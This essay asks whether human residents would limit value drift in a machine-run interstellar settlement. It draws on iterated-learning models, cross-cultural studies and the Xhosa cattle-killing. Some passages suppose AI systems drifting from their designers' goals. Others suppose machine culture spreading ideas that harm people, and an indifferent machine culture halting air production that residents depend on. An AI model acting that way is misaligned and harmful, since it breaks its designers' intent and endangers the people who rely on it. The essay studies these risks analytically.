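# Do living humans keep a space settlement's values from drifting?

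## What is value drift, and what could living humans do about it?

Value drift is a change in what a person, a society or a machine pursues that its earlier self would not have endorsed on reflection. Writers on ethics and AI use the term for people whose commitments change over a lifetime, cultures whose norms shift between generations, and AI systems that depart from the goals their designers gave them. Drift matters most where no outsider can correct it, and a settlement around another star is one of the clearest cases. Some people hold that such a settlement would stay closer to human values if biological humans lived in it. Others doubt that human presence would guarantee much, since human cultures readily change their own values.

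### The settlement and the delay

Nobody has built such a settlement, and existing proposals differ on who would live there. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a version without people in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Small spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light carry an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do any task a person can) and a stock of tiny general-purpose robots. On arrival they build up an industrial base, including an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) includes people, suggesting that AGI probes might prepare colonies for humans to use later or raise a first generation from embryos at the destination. Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* argues for sending conscious robots in place of biological colonists,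 but recommends pursuing both in parallel. Machines do most of the work in all of these proposals, which leaves open what a resident human population would add.

The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light-years away, so settlers there would wait about eight and a half years, at best, for an answer to a question sent home. Settlers a hundred light-years away would wait two centuries, and whoever asked the question would die before the answer arrived.

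Settlements around other stars could not refer urgent questions about their values to a central authority, as institutions on Earth can. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman compare two ways of keeping a large machine-run institution faithful to a complicated goal. Local systems can consult a central source when they are unsure how to interpret the goal, or each can work from its own understanding. Finnveden and his colleagues think an institution would probably rely on the central source as far as communication allows, partly because separate interpreters would tend to acquire slightly different values and might end up in conflict. Between stars, even signals travelling at the speed of light take years, so a settlement running short of air would have to decide who gets it before Earth could reply.

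Earth might not be able to enforce its answer either. MacAskill considers it plausible that star systems will be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever holds one could keep it indefinitely. By the time Earth replies, different people will be living there, and their values may have drifted too.

*Can Deep Altruism Sustain Space Settlement?* (2018) classes permanent settlement as a "deep time" project, one that takes 1,000 years or more. It contrasts monuments, which can outlast the people who built them, with cultural value, which can disappear unless each generation passes it on.

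### Drift and endorsed change

Much value change is not drift. IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity body, defines *value change* neutrally as any modification of people's values or priorities, from a change in one person to a shift between generations. Endorsed change is value change that the earlier holder would accept after learning the facts and arguments behind it.

Suppose the founders of a settlement regard its machines as tools and write a charter that protects only humans. Two centuries later, the residents find good evidence that some of the machines suffer, and they extend the charter's protections to them. If the founders would have agreed after seeing the evidence, this is endorsed change, even if it would have startled them at launch. Now suppose the charter also promises every resident food and air regardless of usefulness, but a long shortage leads the residents to ration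 by usefulness. They keep the ranking after the shortage ends, and six generations later children learn that useless people deserve less. This is drift, because no discovery led to the change and the founders, given a fair account of it, would say that their rule had been broken.

Real cases will be less clear. Finnveden and his co-authors give three grounds for suspecting that an AI system's values have drifted after it took in new information, and these apply fairly well to societies too. The new values may plainly contradict the old ones as originally stated. A less-informed version of the system, given a short but faithful summary of the newer version's values, may be confident that the newer version has broken a rule that was never meant to be broken. Or the system's conclusions may depend on something that should be irrelevant by its own standards, such as the order in which it met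 the arguments.

The second of these tests requires consulting somebody from the earlier state, so the same authors propose storing minds and restarting them as judges. A human society can consult only the documents its earlier members left, and these don't cover every new question. The authors note that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise.

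Even if each generation accepts a small change in values, the first generation might still be appalled by the values of the hundredth. Drift therefore has to be measured against a fixed point, and for a settlement the natural choice is the founders' values.

Measuring drift against the founders' values doesn't make those values right. MacAskill raises the possibility that moral progress needs new people who grow up without too much outside influence on their values. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, identifies two ways AI systems can go wrong, by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by blocking legitimate ones. Living humans could fail in both ways too. Anything that resists change regardless of the reasons for it will hold back the machines' protection as well as the ranking of the useless.

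### Four things people might do

"People would keep the place human" sounds like one idea, but there are at least four different jobs that people might be doing.

Living humans might act as a brake on value drift, meaning that they would slow the change in values without limiting its total. Humans take about twenty years to grow up, learn a good deal from living elders, and can't be retrained quickly. If machines and institutions have to bring them along, the whole society may change more slowly. MacAskill uses "brake" in nearly the opposite sense. He calls death a "natural brake" on the *persistence* of values, because the old die and the young do not inherit their values exactly. The two effects are compatible, and a human population would have both.

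An anchor pulls a society's values back towards a fixed region, so that the total change stays bounded however long the society lasts. The obvious candidate is inherited psychology, meaning the needs, emotions and learning biases that humans share through their genes. The economist Robin Hanson observes, in the talk notes published as Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, that people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, while their laws and mission statements have certainly changed. But for hunger to anchor a society's values, it must not only persist but also push back when the laws stray.

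Living humans also set a floor, a limit on how harmful a culture can become when it needs living people to carry it. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, illustrates this with a case from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief died with the community that had held it. A floor works by letting a culture fail, so it doesn't guide anyone's values or stop a culture that is cruel but sustainable. Kulveit grants that the worst ideologies to last have tended to direct their harm at other groups.

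Finally, people might deliberately veto decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the explicit control people exercise by voting or choosing what to buy from the implicit influence they have because economies and states cannot run without their labour and thought. A veto is a form of explicit control. Implicit influence works more like a minimum standard, because historical systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, however people voted. The two can conflict badly when people choose something that undermines their own basic needs. Kulveit remarks that the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle if they had held a vote.

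People who claim that residents would stop a settlement from drifting often fail to separate these four, so they use evidence for one to support another. People's need to eat is decent evidence for some sort of floor, at least where the society needs them alive, but it is very weak evidence that they would pull a legal system back towards its founders' idea of fairness.

### How a brake differs from an anchor

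Value drift can be modeled as a random walk, with a single number representing a settlement's values. The number starts at zero and changes each generation by an independent random step with a standard deviation of 1, so one unit is the typical change in a generation. The variances (squared standard deviations) of independent steps add, so the standard deviation after *n* generations is √*n*. After 400 generations, or about 10,000 years at 25 years each, it is 20. Roughly a third of settlements with identical founders would then be more than 20 units from where they began.

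A brake that halves every step also halves the spread after 400 generations, from 20 to 10. The spread still keeps growing, and it reaches 20 after 1,600 generations, four times as long as it would take without the brake.

Without the brake, but with an anchor that removes 5% of the accumulated deviation each generation, a deviation of *x* becomes 0.95*x* plus a new random step in the next generation. The variance *V* levels off when the anchor's pull offsets the random steps, at *V* = 0.95²*V* + 1, so *V* = 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3. The spread then stays at about 3.2 indefinitely.

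| Generations | Years | Spread, unaided | Spread with brake (steps halved) | Spread with anchor (5% pull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,600 | 40,000 | 40 | 20 | 3.2 |

For the first thousand years, the brake limits drift at least as well as the anchor. So a society that changed little over three centuries might have had either, and we can't tell which from its record alone. This is a problem because most well-documented cases on Earth cover only a few centuries.

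Real values have many dimensions, and they often change in one direction for a long time, which widens the gap. With an added trend of 0.1 units per generation, the average settlement drifts 40 units in 400 generations, or 20 with the brake, while the anchor stops it at 2.

An anchor is also only as steady as the point it pulls towards. If that point wanders too, at a quarter of the pace of the values themselves, the spread after 400 generations is about 5.8 instead of 3.2. After 1,600 it is over 10, and it never stops growing, so the anchor slows drift but doesn't limit it. This is a plausible scenario. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models people and their AI assistants as moving together through a space of values, under social influence and the pull of AI alignment, while the surrounding social environment takes a random walk and suffers occasional sudden shocks.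 If residents correct the machines by reference to what residents currently think, the correction can keep the settlement's values steady only if the residents' own values don't drift.

Settlements whose values drift below the floor die, while the values of the rest drift freely above it. The effect of a veto depends on the standard its holders apply. If they compare each proposal with the way things are now, they will block large changes but let small ones through, so the veto acts as a brake that slows drift without stopping it. It acts as an anchor, holding values near the founders', only if its holders compare proposals with the founders' values and are prepared to reverse changes their own parents accepted.

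### The claim and the reply

The strongest case the sources support for living humans limiting value drift is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Kulveit and Douglas argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed human participation to thrive. Once machines replace that participation, nothing obliges the institutions to keep serving people. Unlike a purely robotic settlement, one with human residents would have a population with bodily needs that no committee can amend. Residents would notice when the food was bad or their children were unhappy, and they could complain at once, without waiting eight years for Earth to object. Barring genetic engineering, their needs would be much the same in the four-hundredth generation as in the first.

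*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on why superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson objects that their reasoning would condemn any descendants who change, including human ones. He argues that culture should change values pretty fast even without AI, and that it makes humans "quite pliable". In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says people have eagerly changed their values on work, family and death, among other things. He adds that the winners of fights over values then tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result. If he is right, residents are a poor anchor for a settlement's values and an unreliable veto on changes to them, because the people checking for drift will have drifted themselves and will feel fine about it. His argument is weaker against the idea that residents could act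 as a brake, slowing drift. A contributor to *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the worry about drift applies to both humans and AIs, but points out that all change is much faster with AIs.

Both positions mostly extend arguments about Earth, and both are weaker when applied to a space settlement. On Earth, institutions came to depend on people because nothing else could do the work. A settlement that machines built before anyone was born there would depend on its residents only if its designers had arranged it that way, so the mechanism that Kulveit and Douglas fear losing on Earth might never start there. Hanson is generalising from large, rich societies in constant contact with one another. A few thousand people with no neighbours might change their values faster than those societies do, or hardly at all.

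## Does human nature keep values within bounds?

Children don't start life with their parents' values. They have to work them out from what the adults around them say and do, and every generation since the founders will do this with much the same inherited psychology. This is the best reason to think a human population could limit how far a settlement's values drift. However strange the culture becomes, the children who learn it will tend to change it back towards something people find natural.

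The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others have developed this thought into cultural attraction theory. They argue that people rarely copy an idea exactly, but rebuild it from fragments and fill the gaps with whatever seems obvious. Because human minds are alike, people tend to fill the gaps in similar ways, so stories and customs passed on by many people cluster around a few forms, which Sperber calls attractors.

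### Where a chain of learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish proved a result of this kind in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). They studied language, but they think the result also applies to legends, religious concepts and social norms. In their model, the first learner watches some behaviour, guesses the rule behind it and acts on that guess. A second learner watches the first and does the same, and so on down the line.

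Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible rule before seeing any evidence. After seeing some behaviour, the learner multiplies each rule's prior probability by the chance that the rule would produce that behaviour, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the rescaled probabilities are the posterior. The learner then samples from the posterior, meaning that it picks a rule at random, with each rule's chance of being picked equal to its posterior probability.

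Suppose a settlement's founders believe in equal rations for everyone (value B), but children more easily absorb the idea of feeding their own relatives first (value A). The children's priors are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Each child watches one adult hand out food once, and adults act on their own value 80% of the time.

A child who sees an equal ration gives A a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and B a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the posterior probability of A is 0.14/0.38, or 37%. For a child who sees favouritism, it is 0.56/0.62, or 90%. The founders all hold B, so the first child sees an equal ration with probability 0.8 and favouritism with probability 0.2. The chance that this child adopts A is therefore 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 48%. The chance of adopting A rises to 63% in the next generation and 68% in the one after, and tends to 70%.

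If the founders had held A instead, the chance of A would have been 80% in the first generation, then 73%, then 71%, approaching the same 70%. If the learners have the opposite prior, the chance of A approaches 30% whether or not the founders held A.

The founders' values eventually stop affecting the outcome because the founders' conduct is a single piece of evidence that each retelling blurs, while every learner applies the prior again. Suppose the teacher holds each value *h* with its prior probability *P*(*h*). The learner then sees behaviour *d* with exactly the probability *P*(*d*) that the prior predicts, and adopts *h* with probability Σ *P*(*h*|*d*)*P*(*d*), summed over all possible behaviour, which equals *P*(*h*). As long as any value can eventually give way to any other, the chain converges to the prior from every starting point. In a laboratory version, people passed a mathematical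 relationship down a chain of learners, and it came to reflect the learners' biases, as the model predicts.

Inherited psychology does limit drift, because its pull doesn't weaken with time. But it pulls values towards what children find easy to learn, which may be quite different from what the founders valued. Griffiths and Kalish show that the same figures give the share of a large population holding each belief, if each learner watches one randomly chosen member. So in the example, a settlement where everybody believed in equal rations becomes one where 30% do. Unless the founders would have endorsed that change, inherited psychology has caused drift. The risk of such drift is greater when the founders' ideals are unusually demanding.

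### Teaching weakens the pull

Griffiths and Kalish found that giving each learner more evidence slows the chain without changing where it ends. The slowdown can be very large. The table varies only the number of actions each child in the ration example sees before settling on a value. The gap is the difference between the current chance of holding A and its long-run level of 70%.

| Actions each child sees | Share of the gap closed per generation | Time to close half the gap |
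|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | under one generation |
| 5 | 21% | 3 generations (75 years) |
| 10 | 5% | 12 generations (about 300 years) |
| 20 | 0.45% | 154 generations (about 3,800 years) |

Thorough teaching would therefore protect the founders' values from human nature for thousands of years. It would protect any values that replaced them just as well, so a settlement that came to rank people by usefulness, and taught the ranking carefully, could not count on its children to reject it. A remote settlement might well teach carefully, since it would probably have patient machine tutors and a complete archive, and its residents would have few other sources of ideas.

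People may also adopt the likeliest value rather than sample. In that case, a child who sees one equal ration gives A a probability of only 37% and adopts B, while a child who sees favouritism adopts A. Everybody copies what they saw, copying goes wrong 20% of the time in both directions, and the chain tends to 50:50. This holds for any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8, even a child who sees an equal ration adopts A, so B disappears in one generation.

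The result changes again if some situations reveal nothing about an adult's values, as when there is plenty of food and nobody has to choose between relatives and strangers. Suppose half the occasions a child might see are like this. A child who has learned nothing falls back on the prior and adopts A. The chain then settles at 86% for A, whether the prior is 0.51 or 0.79, so a faint leaning in individuals can produce a large majority in the culture. Griffiths and Kalish cite evidence that people often match their choices to the probabilities, as samplers do, but they leave open which method is closer to how children learn a language, and the question is also unsettled for values.

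Real children also watch more than one person, and in versions of the model that allow for this, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone. They are also selective about whom they copy. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* describes tendencies to adopt the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict and to imitate people with prestige. Conformity can keep a group distinctive for a long time, regardless of what its members would find natural. Prestige gives one admired eccentric great influence, particularly among a few thousand people. Vallinder adds that in small populations, chance alone can wipe out some cultural traits and make others universal.

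The proof also requires all learners to have the same prior. According to *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, Navarro and colleagues found that when people with different biases learn from one another, the stronger biases come to dominate. A few zealots in a founding crew might then shape a settlement's values more than everyone else's mild preferences do.

A prior also doesn't have to come from the genes. *Model 16*, a tutorial on Bayesian iterated learning, allows for expectations that are innate, cognitively attractive or picked up from the surrounding culture. To the extent that settlers' children get their expectations from the settlement, those expectations will change with its culture and only slow its drift. The anchor claim therefore holds only if a large share of the expectations is innate and that share concerns things the founders cared about.

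### What people everywhere seem to share

There is fairly good evidence that human societies share moral values at a general level. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the ethnographic record of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation. The societies came from six regions of the world, and each had at least 1,200 pages of description and an ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year. Two of them read 3,460 paragraphs, and a third coder who didn't know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 that looked relevant. They found 962 judgments of cooperative behaviour, of which 961 were favourable.

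The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other passages about Chuuk describe respecting property as good.

| Behaviour people approved of | Share of the 60 societies |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping relatives | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
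| Deferring to superiors | 58% |
| Bravery | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

These are probably underestimates, since societies with longer descriptions yielded more of the seven. A later computer analysis of accounts from another 196 societies again found most of the seven in most places.

The near-perfect score is partly due to the method. Curry and colleagues told their coders to count the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, so the coding was unlikely to pick up disapproval. The method also partly explains the low figure for fairness. They counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, left out general praise for sharing, and at first often disagreed about which cases qualified. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of supernatural punishment in 15 cultures, warns that databases of this kind have systematic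 gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories.

Some critics think the list is too short. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that it neglects disgust, and the psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the study, says it also neglects sex and the treatment of the dead. These objections challenge the theory that morality is all about cooperation, but they don't weaken the anchor claim. If Bloom is right that people everywhere moralise such things, humans share more moral concerns than Curry and colleagues counted.

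Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban's comment is more worrying for a settlement. They describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another, and the two then judged how to split the earnings. Both believed in fairness, but the harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money by work done, and the other player thought it fairer to divide it equally. A settlement could go from equal rations to rations by usefulness while everyone still believed in fairness, because the most useful residents got to decide what it meant.

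Curry and colleagues also could not measure how strongly people held each value or which one took priority when two conflicted. It seemed to them that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. Much of what the founders would call drift could be changes in how people rank the seven values, even if they still hold all of them.

Surveys of individuals support a similar view. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, sorted values into ten types and tested the scheme on 97 samples from 44 countries. He arranged the types in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. People who prize power, for instance, tend to care less about others' welfare. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested a finer version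 with 19 values on 53,472 people. Their questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants.

Other tests have found weaker support. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers using a shorter questionnaire in the European Social Survey could separate only seven values, and that the answers were not comparable enough to justify comparing national averages. That makes it risky to use these surveys to measure how far a population's values have moved. Even a perfect circle would not be enough to support the anchor claim, because the circle describes which values conflict but not which ones a society will put first. A settlement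 could shift from caring about strangers to caring about rank, and its residents' answers would still form a circle.

To test whether genes affect values, twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the identical twins' values are more alike, genes probably contribute. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues note in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (2016) that twin studies have found genetic influences common to values and personality. They calculated a genetic score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low, and found that the score's association with values rose on one side of Schwartz's circle and fell on the other.

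Genes do seem to influence what people value. But twin studies explain why people differ, whereas human nature would keep values from drifting through what people have in common. For example, humans have two legs because of their genes, yet genes account for hardly any of the variation in how many legs people have. Evidence that values are heritable therefore shows that a settlement's inherited leanings could change, but not much about what holds them in place.

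### How wide is the range?

Hanson sees no obvious limits to the values human cultures could adopt, so he doesn't think machines make drift much worse. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, disagreed in an online discussion. He thinks human biology very strongly biases people towards certain values, even if it sets no hard limits, and that AI systems need not share those biases.

The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because Hanson is talking about which values people can hold and Garfinkel about which ones they are likely to hold. In the iterated-learning model, a value with a tiny prior probability can still turn up occasionally. The biases Garfinkel describes are less reassuring the more alternatives there are. Suppose one familiar moral outlook is ten times as easy to learn as each of 256 alternatives. A chain of samplers will hold the familiar outlook 10/266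 of the time, or about 4%. Strong biases can therefore coexist with a wide range of outcomes, and nobody has a good count of the alternatives.

Slavery is a useful test because the record is long and most people now have a firm view of it. For thousands of years, societies across much of the world kept slaves and thought it normal. Almost every government has outlawed it over roughly the last 250 years, too short a time for genes to have changed much. This supports Hanson's view, because the same inherited psychology was compatible with both outlooks on a question that many people today would put near the centre of their morality.

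Universal human values also do little to limit drift. Curry and colleagues found respect for property almost everywhere, but who could own what varied considerably, and some societies let people own each other. A slaveholder could follow widely shared values by helping his relatives, returning favours, deferring to his superiors, fighting bravely and leaving his neighbour's goods alone. Respect for property even worked against slaves, because they counted as property.

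The biases Garfinkel describes still explain something that unlimited plasticity does not. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled in very different societies, and their owners relied on force to stop them. If culture could teach people anything, some society should have raised slaves who generally didn't mind being enslaved. Inherited psychology seems to have led enslaved people to keep resisting. Their resistance didn't reliably end slavery, which in many places lasted for centuries despite it. Machines doing the same work might not resist at all, which is the difference Garfinkel has in mind.

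Garfinkel also thinks that many changes in values followed from changes in technology and economic life. He doubts, for example, that people took up farming because they had become fonder of slavery or hierarchy. He guesses that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. On this view, biology permits a broad range of values, and material conditions largely determine where in that range a society falls. A settlement that lives on machine labour inside sealed habitats would have material conditions unlike any on Earth. If Garfinkel is right, its values would probably change to suit those conditions, and an unchanged human nature would not restore the founders' values.

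Some customs don't fit anyone's material conditions. Families in China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and mourners in some societies ate their dead, which spread a fatal brain disease. Vallinder describes models in which punishment and reputation support cooperation. In these models, the same mechanisms support any equally costly behaviour, including behaviour that benefits no one. People's readiness to enforce their group's rules may be one of the most dependable parts of human nature, and it applies to almost any rule.

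### If the settlers' genes change

The settlers' inherited psychology, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed, would change over thousands of years, beginning with the choice of crew.

Suppose that genes account for 30% of the variation in some trait, such as patience with authority, and that the organisers choose founders who average two standard deviations above the human average. If the founders' children grow up in ordinary conditions, standard quantitative genetics predicts that they will average only 0.6 standard deviations above it, closer to ordinary people than to their parents, because most of what made the founders unusual was not genetic.

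Selection in the new environment could then move the average again. If the people who have children score a tenth of a standard deviation above their generation's average on the same trait, the next generation's average rises by 0.03 standard deviations. At that rate, the average would move a full standard deviation in about 33 generations, or a little over 800 years. That is slow compared with cultural change but well within the life of a deep-time project.

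Culture may hide changes like these. Bill Thompson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith simulated a population in which genes and language evolve together. In the model, described in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, each individual carries perhaps 100 genes that together set a leaning towards one of two types of language. Individuals who speak the same type as their neighbours have more children. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports results for two starting populations. In one, everybody could learn only the first type, and in the other, nobody had a preference. Both populations ended with a very weak inherited leaning towards the first type, which almost everyone spoke.

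If values behave like this, a nearly universal value may rest on only a slight genetic bias, and we can't tell from the surveys of human universals whether a bias is slight or strong. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) also argue, in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, that culture can shield the strength of innate biases from natural selection, which leaves the genes behind them free to drift.

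The ration example shows how that could take a settlement by surprise. If learners adopt the most likely value and half of all occasions are uninformative, 86% of residents favour their relatives for any prior between 0.5 and 0.8. That prior, the settlers' inherited leaning, could weaken from 0.79 to 0.51 over many centuries without visibly changing anyone's conduct. If it then slipped just below 0.5, the share would fall from 86% to 36% in one generation and to 21% in the next. A real population would change less abruptly, because people's leanings vary and wouldn't all fall below 0.5 at once. Still, a long record of stable conduct would be poor evidence that the inherited leaning hadn't weakened.

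The environment can also change where values settle, even when genes stay the same. In one laboratory experiment on iterated learning, people converged on different languages depending on the range of things they had to describe. Children who grow up among airlocks and ration schedules may likewise find different rules obvious than children who grow up among fields.

Gene editing would act much faster than selection, and it would let residents change the inherited leanings that are meant to keep their values from drifting. Parents who had come to favour their own relatives could choose embryos likely to grow up feeling the same way. If that raised the prior for favouritism from 0.7 to 0.9, the long-run share of samplers who believe in equal rations would fall from 30% to 10%. The founders could use the same technique to give their descendants a leaning towards the charter, but they would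 be deciding what people not yet born will find natural. They could also send frozen embryos from Earth, so that later generations could bring the old leanings back if they still wanted them.

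## Does a society that depends on people have to keep serving them?

People will still need food and company in the four-hundredth generation, but those needs can keep a society's values from drifting only if the society loses something by ignoring them. Through most of history societies did lose something, because hungry people grow less food, pay less tax and fight badly. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states serving people's interests, and that we rarely notice it because nobody has lived without it.

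### What institutions have needed from people

In the United States, pay for work has been around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is now around 70%. Largely the same people do the work and spend the money. A café sells coffee to customers who have money because other employers needed their labour, and nobody has to care whether those customers get their coffee. People also steer the economy on purpose, through boycotts, strikes and donations. This explicit control partly depends on the implicit control they have as workers and consumers, because a strike works only if the employer can't do without the strikers.

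States needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this reliance pushed governments to become more inclusive. Kulveit and colleagues add that even a dictator needs police who obey, so he can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other outside income, are a partial test. They need less from their citizens, and they can keep the loyalty of elites and the army by sharing out money. But Norway was a settled democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one for half a century. It still taxes its people and needs their work, so this is only modest evidence that voting rights can outlast a state's dependence on its citizens.

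A society can depend on people and still serve them badly. Slaveholders depended heavily on slaves, and fed them enough to keep them working. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming spread because it fed more people from the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory, even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease. Farming societies depended on human labour, but served their labourers worse than hunting and gathering had.

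An institution that needs people has a reason to keep enough of them alive, fit and cooperative, but much less reason to look after anyone else. The founders' charter promises every resident food regardless of usefulness. If the settlement depends on its workers, it has a strong reason to feed them first in a shortage, which the founders would call drift.

### How the floor works

The argument about culture starts with how ideas spread. Ideas vary, some spread better than others, and people pass them on faithfully enough for the successful ones to last. Until recently, ideas could spread only through living people, so an idea that killed its believers faster than they won converts would disappear. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Kulveit compares such ideas to germs. Ebola spreads poorly because it kills too many hosts too quickly, while Covid spread well partly because it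 left most of its hosts alive.

A simple model from epidemiology shows how low this floor is. Suppose each believer converts β people a year while the idea is still rare. Believers die or lose interest at an ordinary rate *m*, and the belief kills them at an extra rate *v*. The average believer then remains one for 1/(*m* + *v*) years and makes *R* = β/(*m* + *v*) converts. The idea spreads only if *R* is above 1, so *v* must be less than β − *m*.

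If a believer makes one convert every five years and would normally keep the belief for twenty, β is 0.2 and *m* is 0.05. A harmless belief then has an *R* of 4, while one with a *v* of 0.2 has an *R* of 0.8 and dies out. *R* stays above 1 as long as *v* is below 0.15, so a belief could kill about one in seven of its believers every year and still spread, as long as there were new people to convert.

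The limit no longer applies when a germ lives mainly in another species. If a virus spreads among bats and only occasionally infects people, killing those people doesn't make it rarer among bats. Kulveit worries that AI systems could become the main carriers of culture. An idea's spread would then depend on how fast machines adopted and dropped it, not on *v*, the rate at which it killed people, so a culture could keep spreading among machines even after it had killed every human who held it.

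### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit's figures for the Xhosa cattle-killing are fairly well supported. The historian J. B. Peires gives the same ones in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987) and says they agree with his own estimates. The figure of 400,000 cattle comes from a colonial official's letter, written four months before the killing ended, and the figure of 40,000 deaths comes from a newspaper and a bishop. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession* (2026), an opinion piece, gives 300,000 to 400,000 cattle. At least another 40,000 people left home to look for food, and the colonial government gave away almost all the land the Xhosa still held.

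It is less clear that the belief died because its believers did. An earlier article by Peires, *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1986), follows the prophecy through its failures. Nongqawuse, the young prophetess, first expected the dead to rise in August 1856. They didn't, and further disappointments followed in November, January and February. At least 85% of the men in the seven worst-affected chiefdoms of British Kaffraria, the annexed part of Xhosa territory, joined in, but the rest held out, so each time she and her uncle could blame the people who had kept their cattle. The movement collapsed after a last disappointment in May 1857, when most Xhosa were either dead or wandering in search of food. Because starvation and disproof came together, we can't easily say which of them ended the belief. A settlement couldn't rely on disproof, because many harmful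 values, such as ranking people by usefulness, involve no predictions that could fail.

Kulveit also overstates how completely the belief vanished. Some forty years before Nongqawuse, the prophet Nxele had told people to kill all red cattle and destroy their corn, and had tried to raise the dead from a cavern. In the war of 1850–53, the prophet Mlanjeni told people to kill their yellow and dun cattle. Peires records that after the disaster, prophecies of a great upheaval and a coming redeemer, the Broad-Chested One, remained influential well into the twentieth century. This fits the comparison with germs, because the version that required killing every animal died out, while a related one that its believers could survive carried on.

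Who kept their cattle depended on disease and values as well as wisdom. Lungsickness, a cattle disease that arrived on a European ship, had already killed about 100,000 animals, and Peires finds that the prophecy gained little support where the disease had not reached. Chief Anta's people, high in the hills, escaped the disease and took no part in the killing. Believers called themselves "soft", meaning willing to put the common good before their own, and called the others "hard", or stingy. One leading unbeliever, Soga, had broken with the custom of sharing food and sold his corn and meat instead.

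So the people who survived with their herds included many who had already given up the old ethic of mutual aid. By removing a deadly practice, a floor can favour people whose other values the society's founders would have disliked.

### Hostile or indifferent?

Readers who discussed Kulveit's essay online raised good objections. One pointed out that there are more than nine million Xhosa today, which makes them an odd example of how a people might die out. The same reader thought the argument proved too much, since most of the world's ideas spread without any help from Xhosa minds but haven't evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Another asked why a culture that didn't need people would be hostile to them rather than indifferent.

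The Xhosa's survival doesn't count against the floor, which is supposed to stop a deadly belief before it kills everyone, but it does make the case a poor example of extinction. The second part of the objection is harder to answer. Still, ideas that spread among foreigners, unlike ideas that spread among machines, have to suit beings who eat, breathe and raise children, so the Xhosa will usually be able to survive them too.

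Kulveit himself predicts a milder outcome than extinction by prophecy. He expects the successful ideas to be ones that persuade people to spend their resources on using AI to spread those ideas. Another participant credits him with examples that include people who hand their wealth to AIs they see as humanity's rightful successors and people who retreat into machines that keep them happy. These cases all depend on AI changing what people want, and on people owning something worth having. Residents with no property would be less at risk from persuasion but more likely to be neglected.

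Neglect is much more dangerous away from Earth. Kulveit and colleagues describe how an economy run by and for AI could harm people without any hostility, by outbidding them for land and energy or by letting the supply chains they depend on decay. On Earth, people abandoned by the economy could still breathe, and some could farm, but in a sealed habitat somebody has to keep making the air. A machine culture that was indifferent to the residents might stop making it to save power, which would kill them.

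### Residents whom the machines don't need

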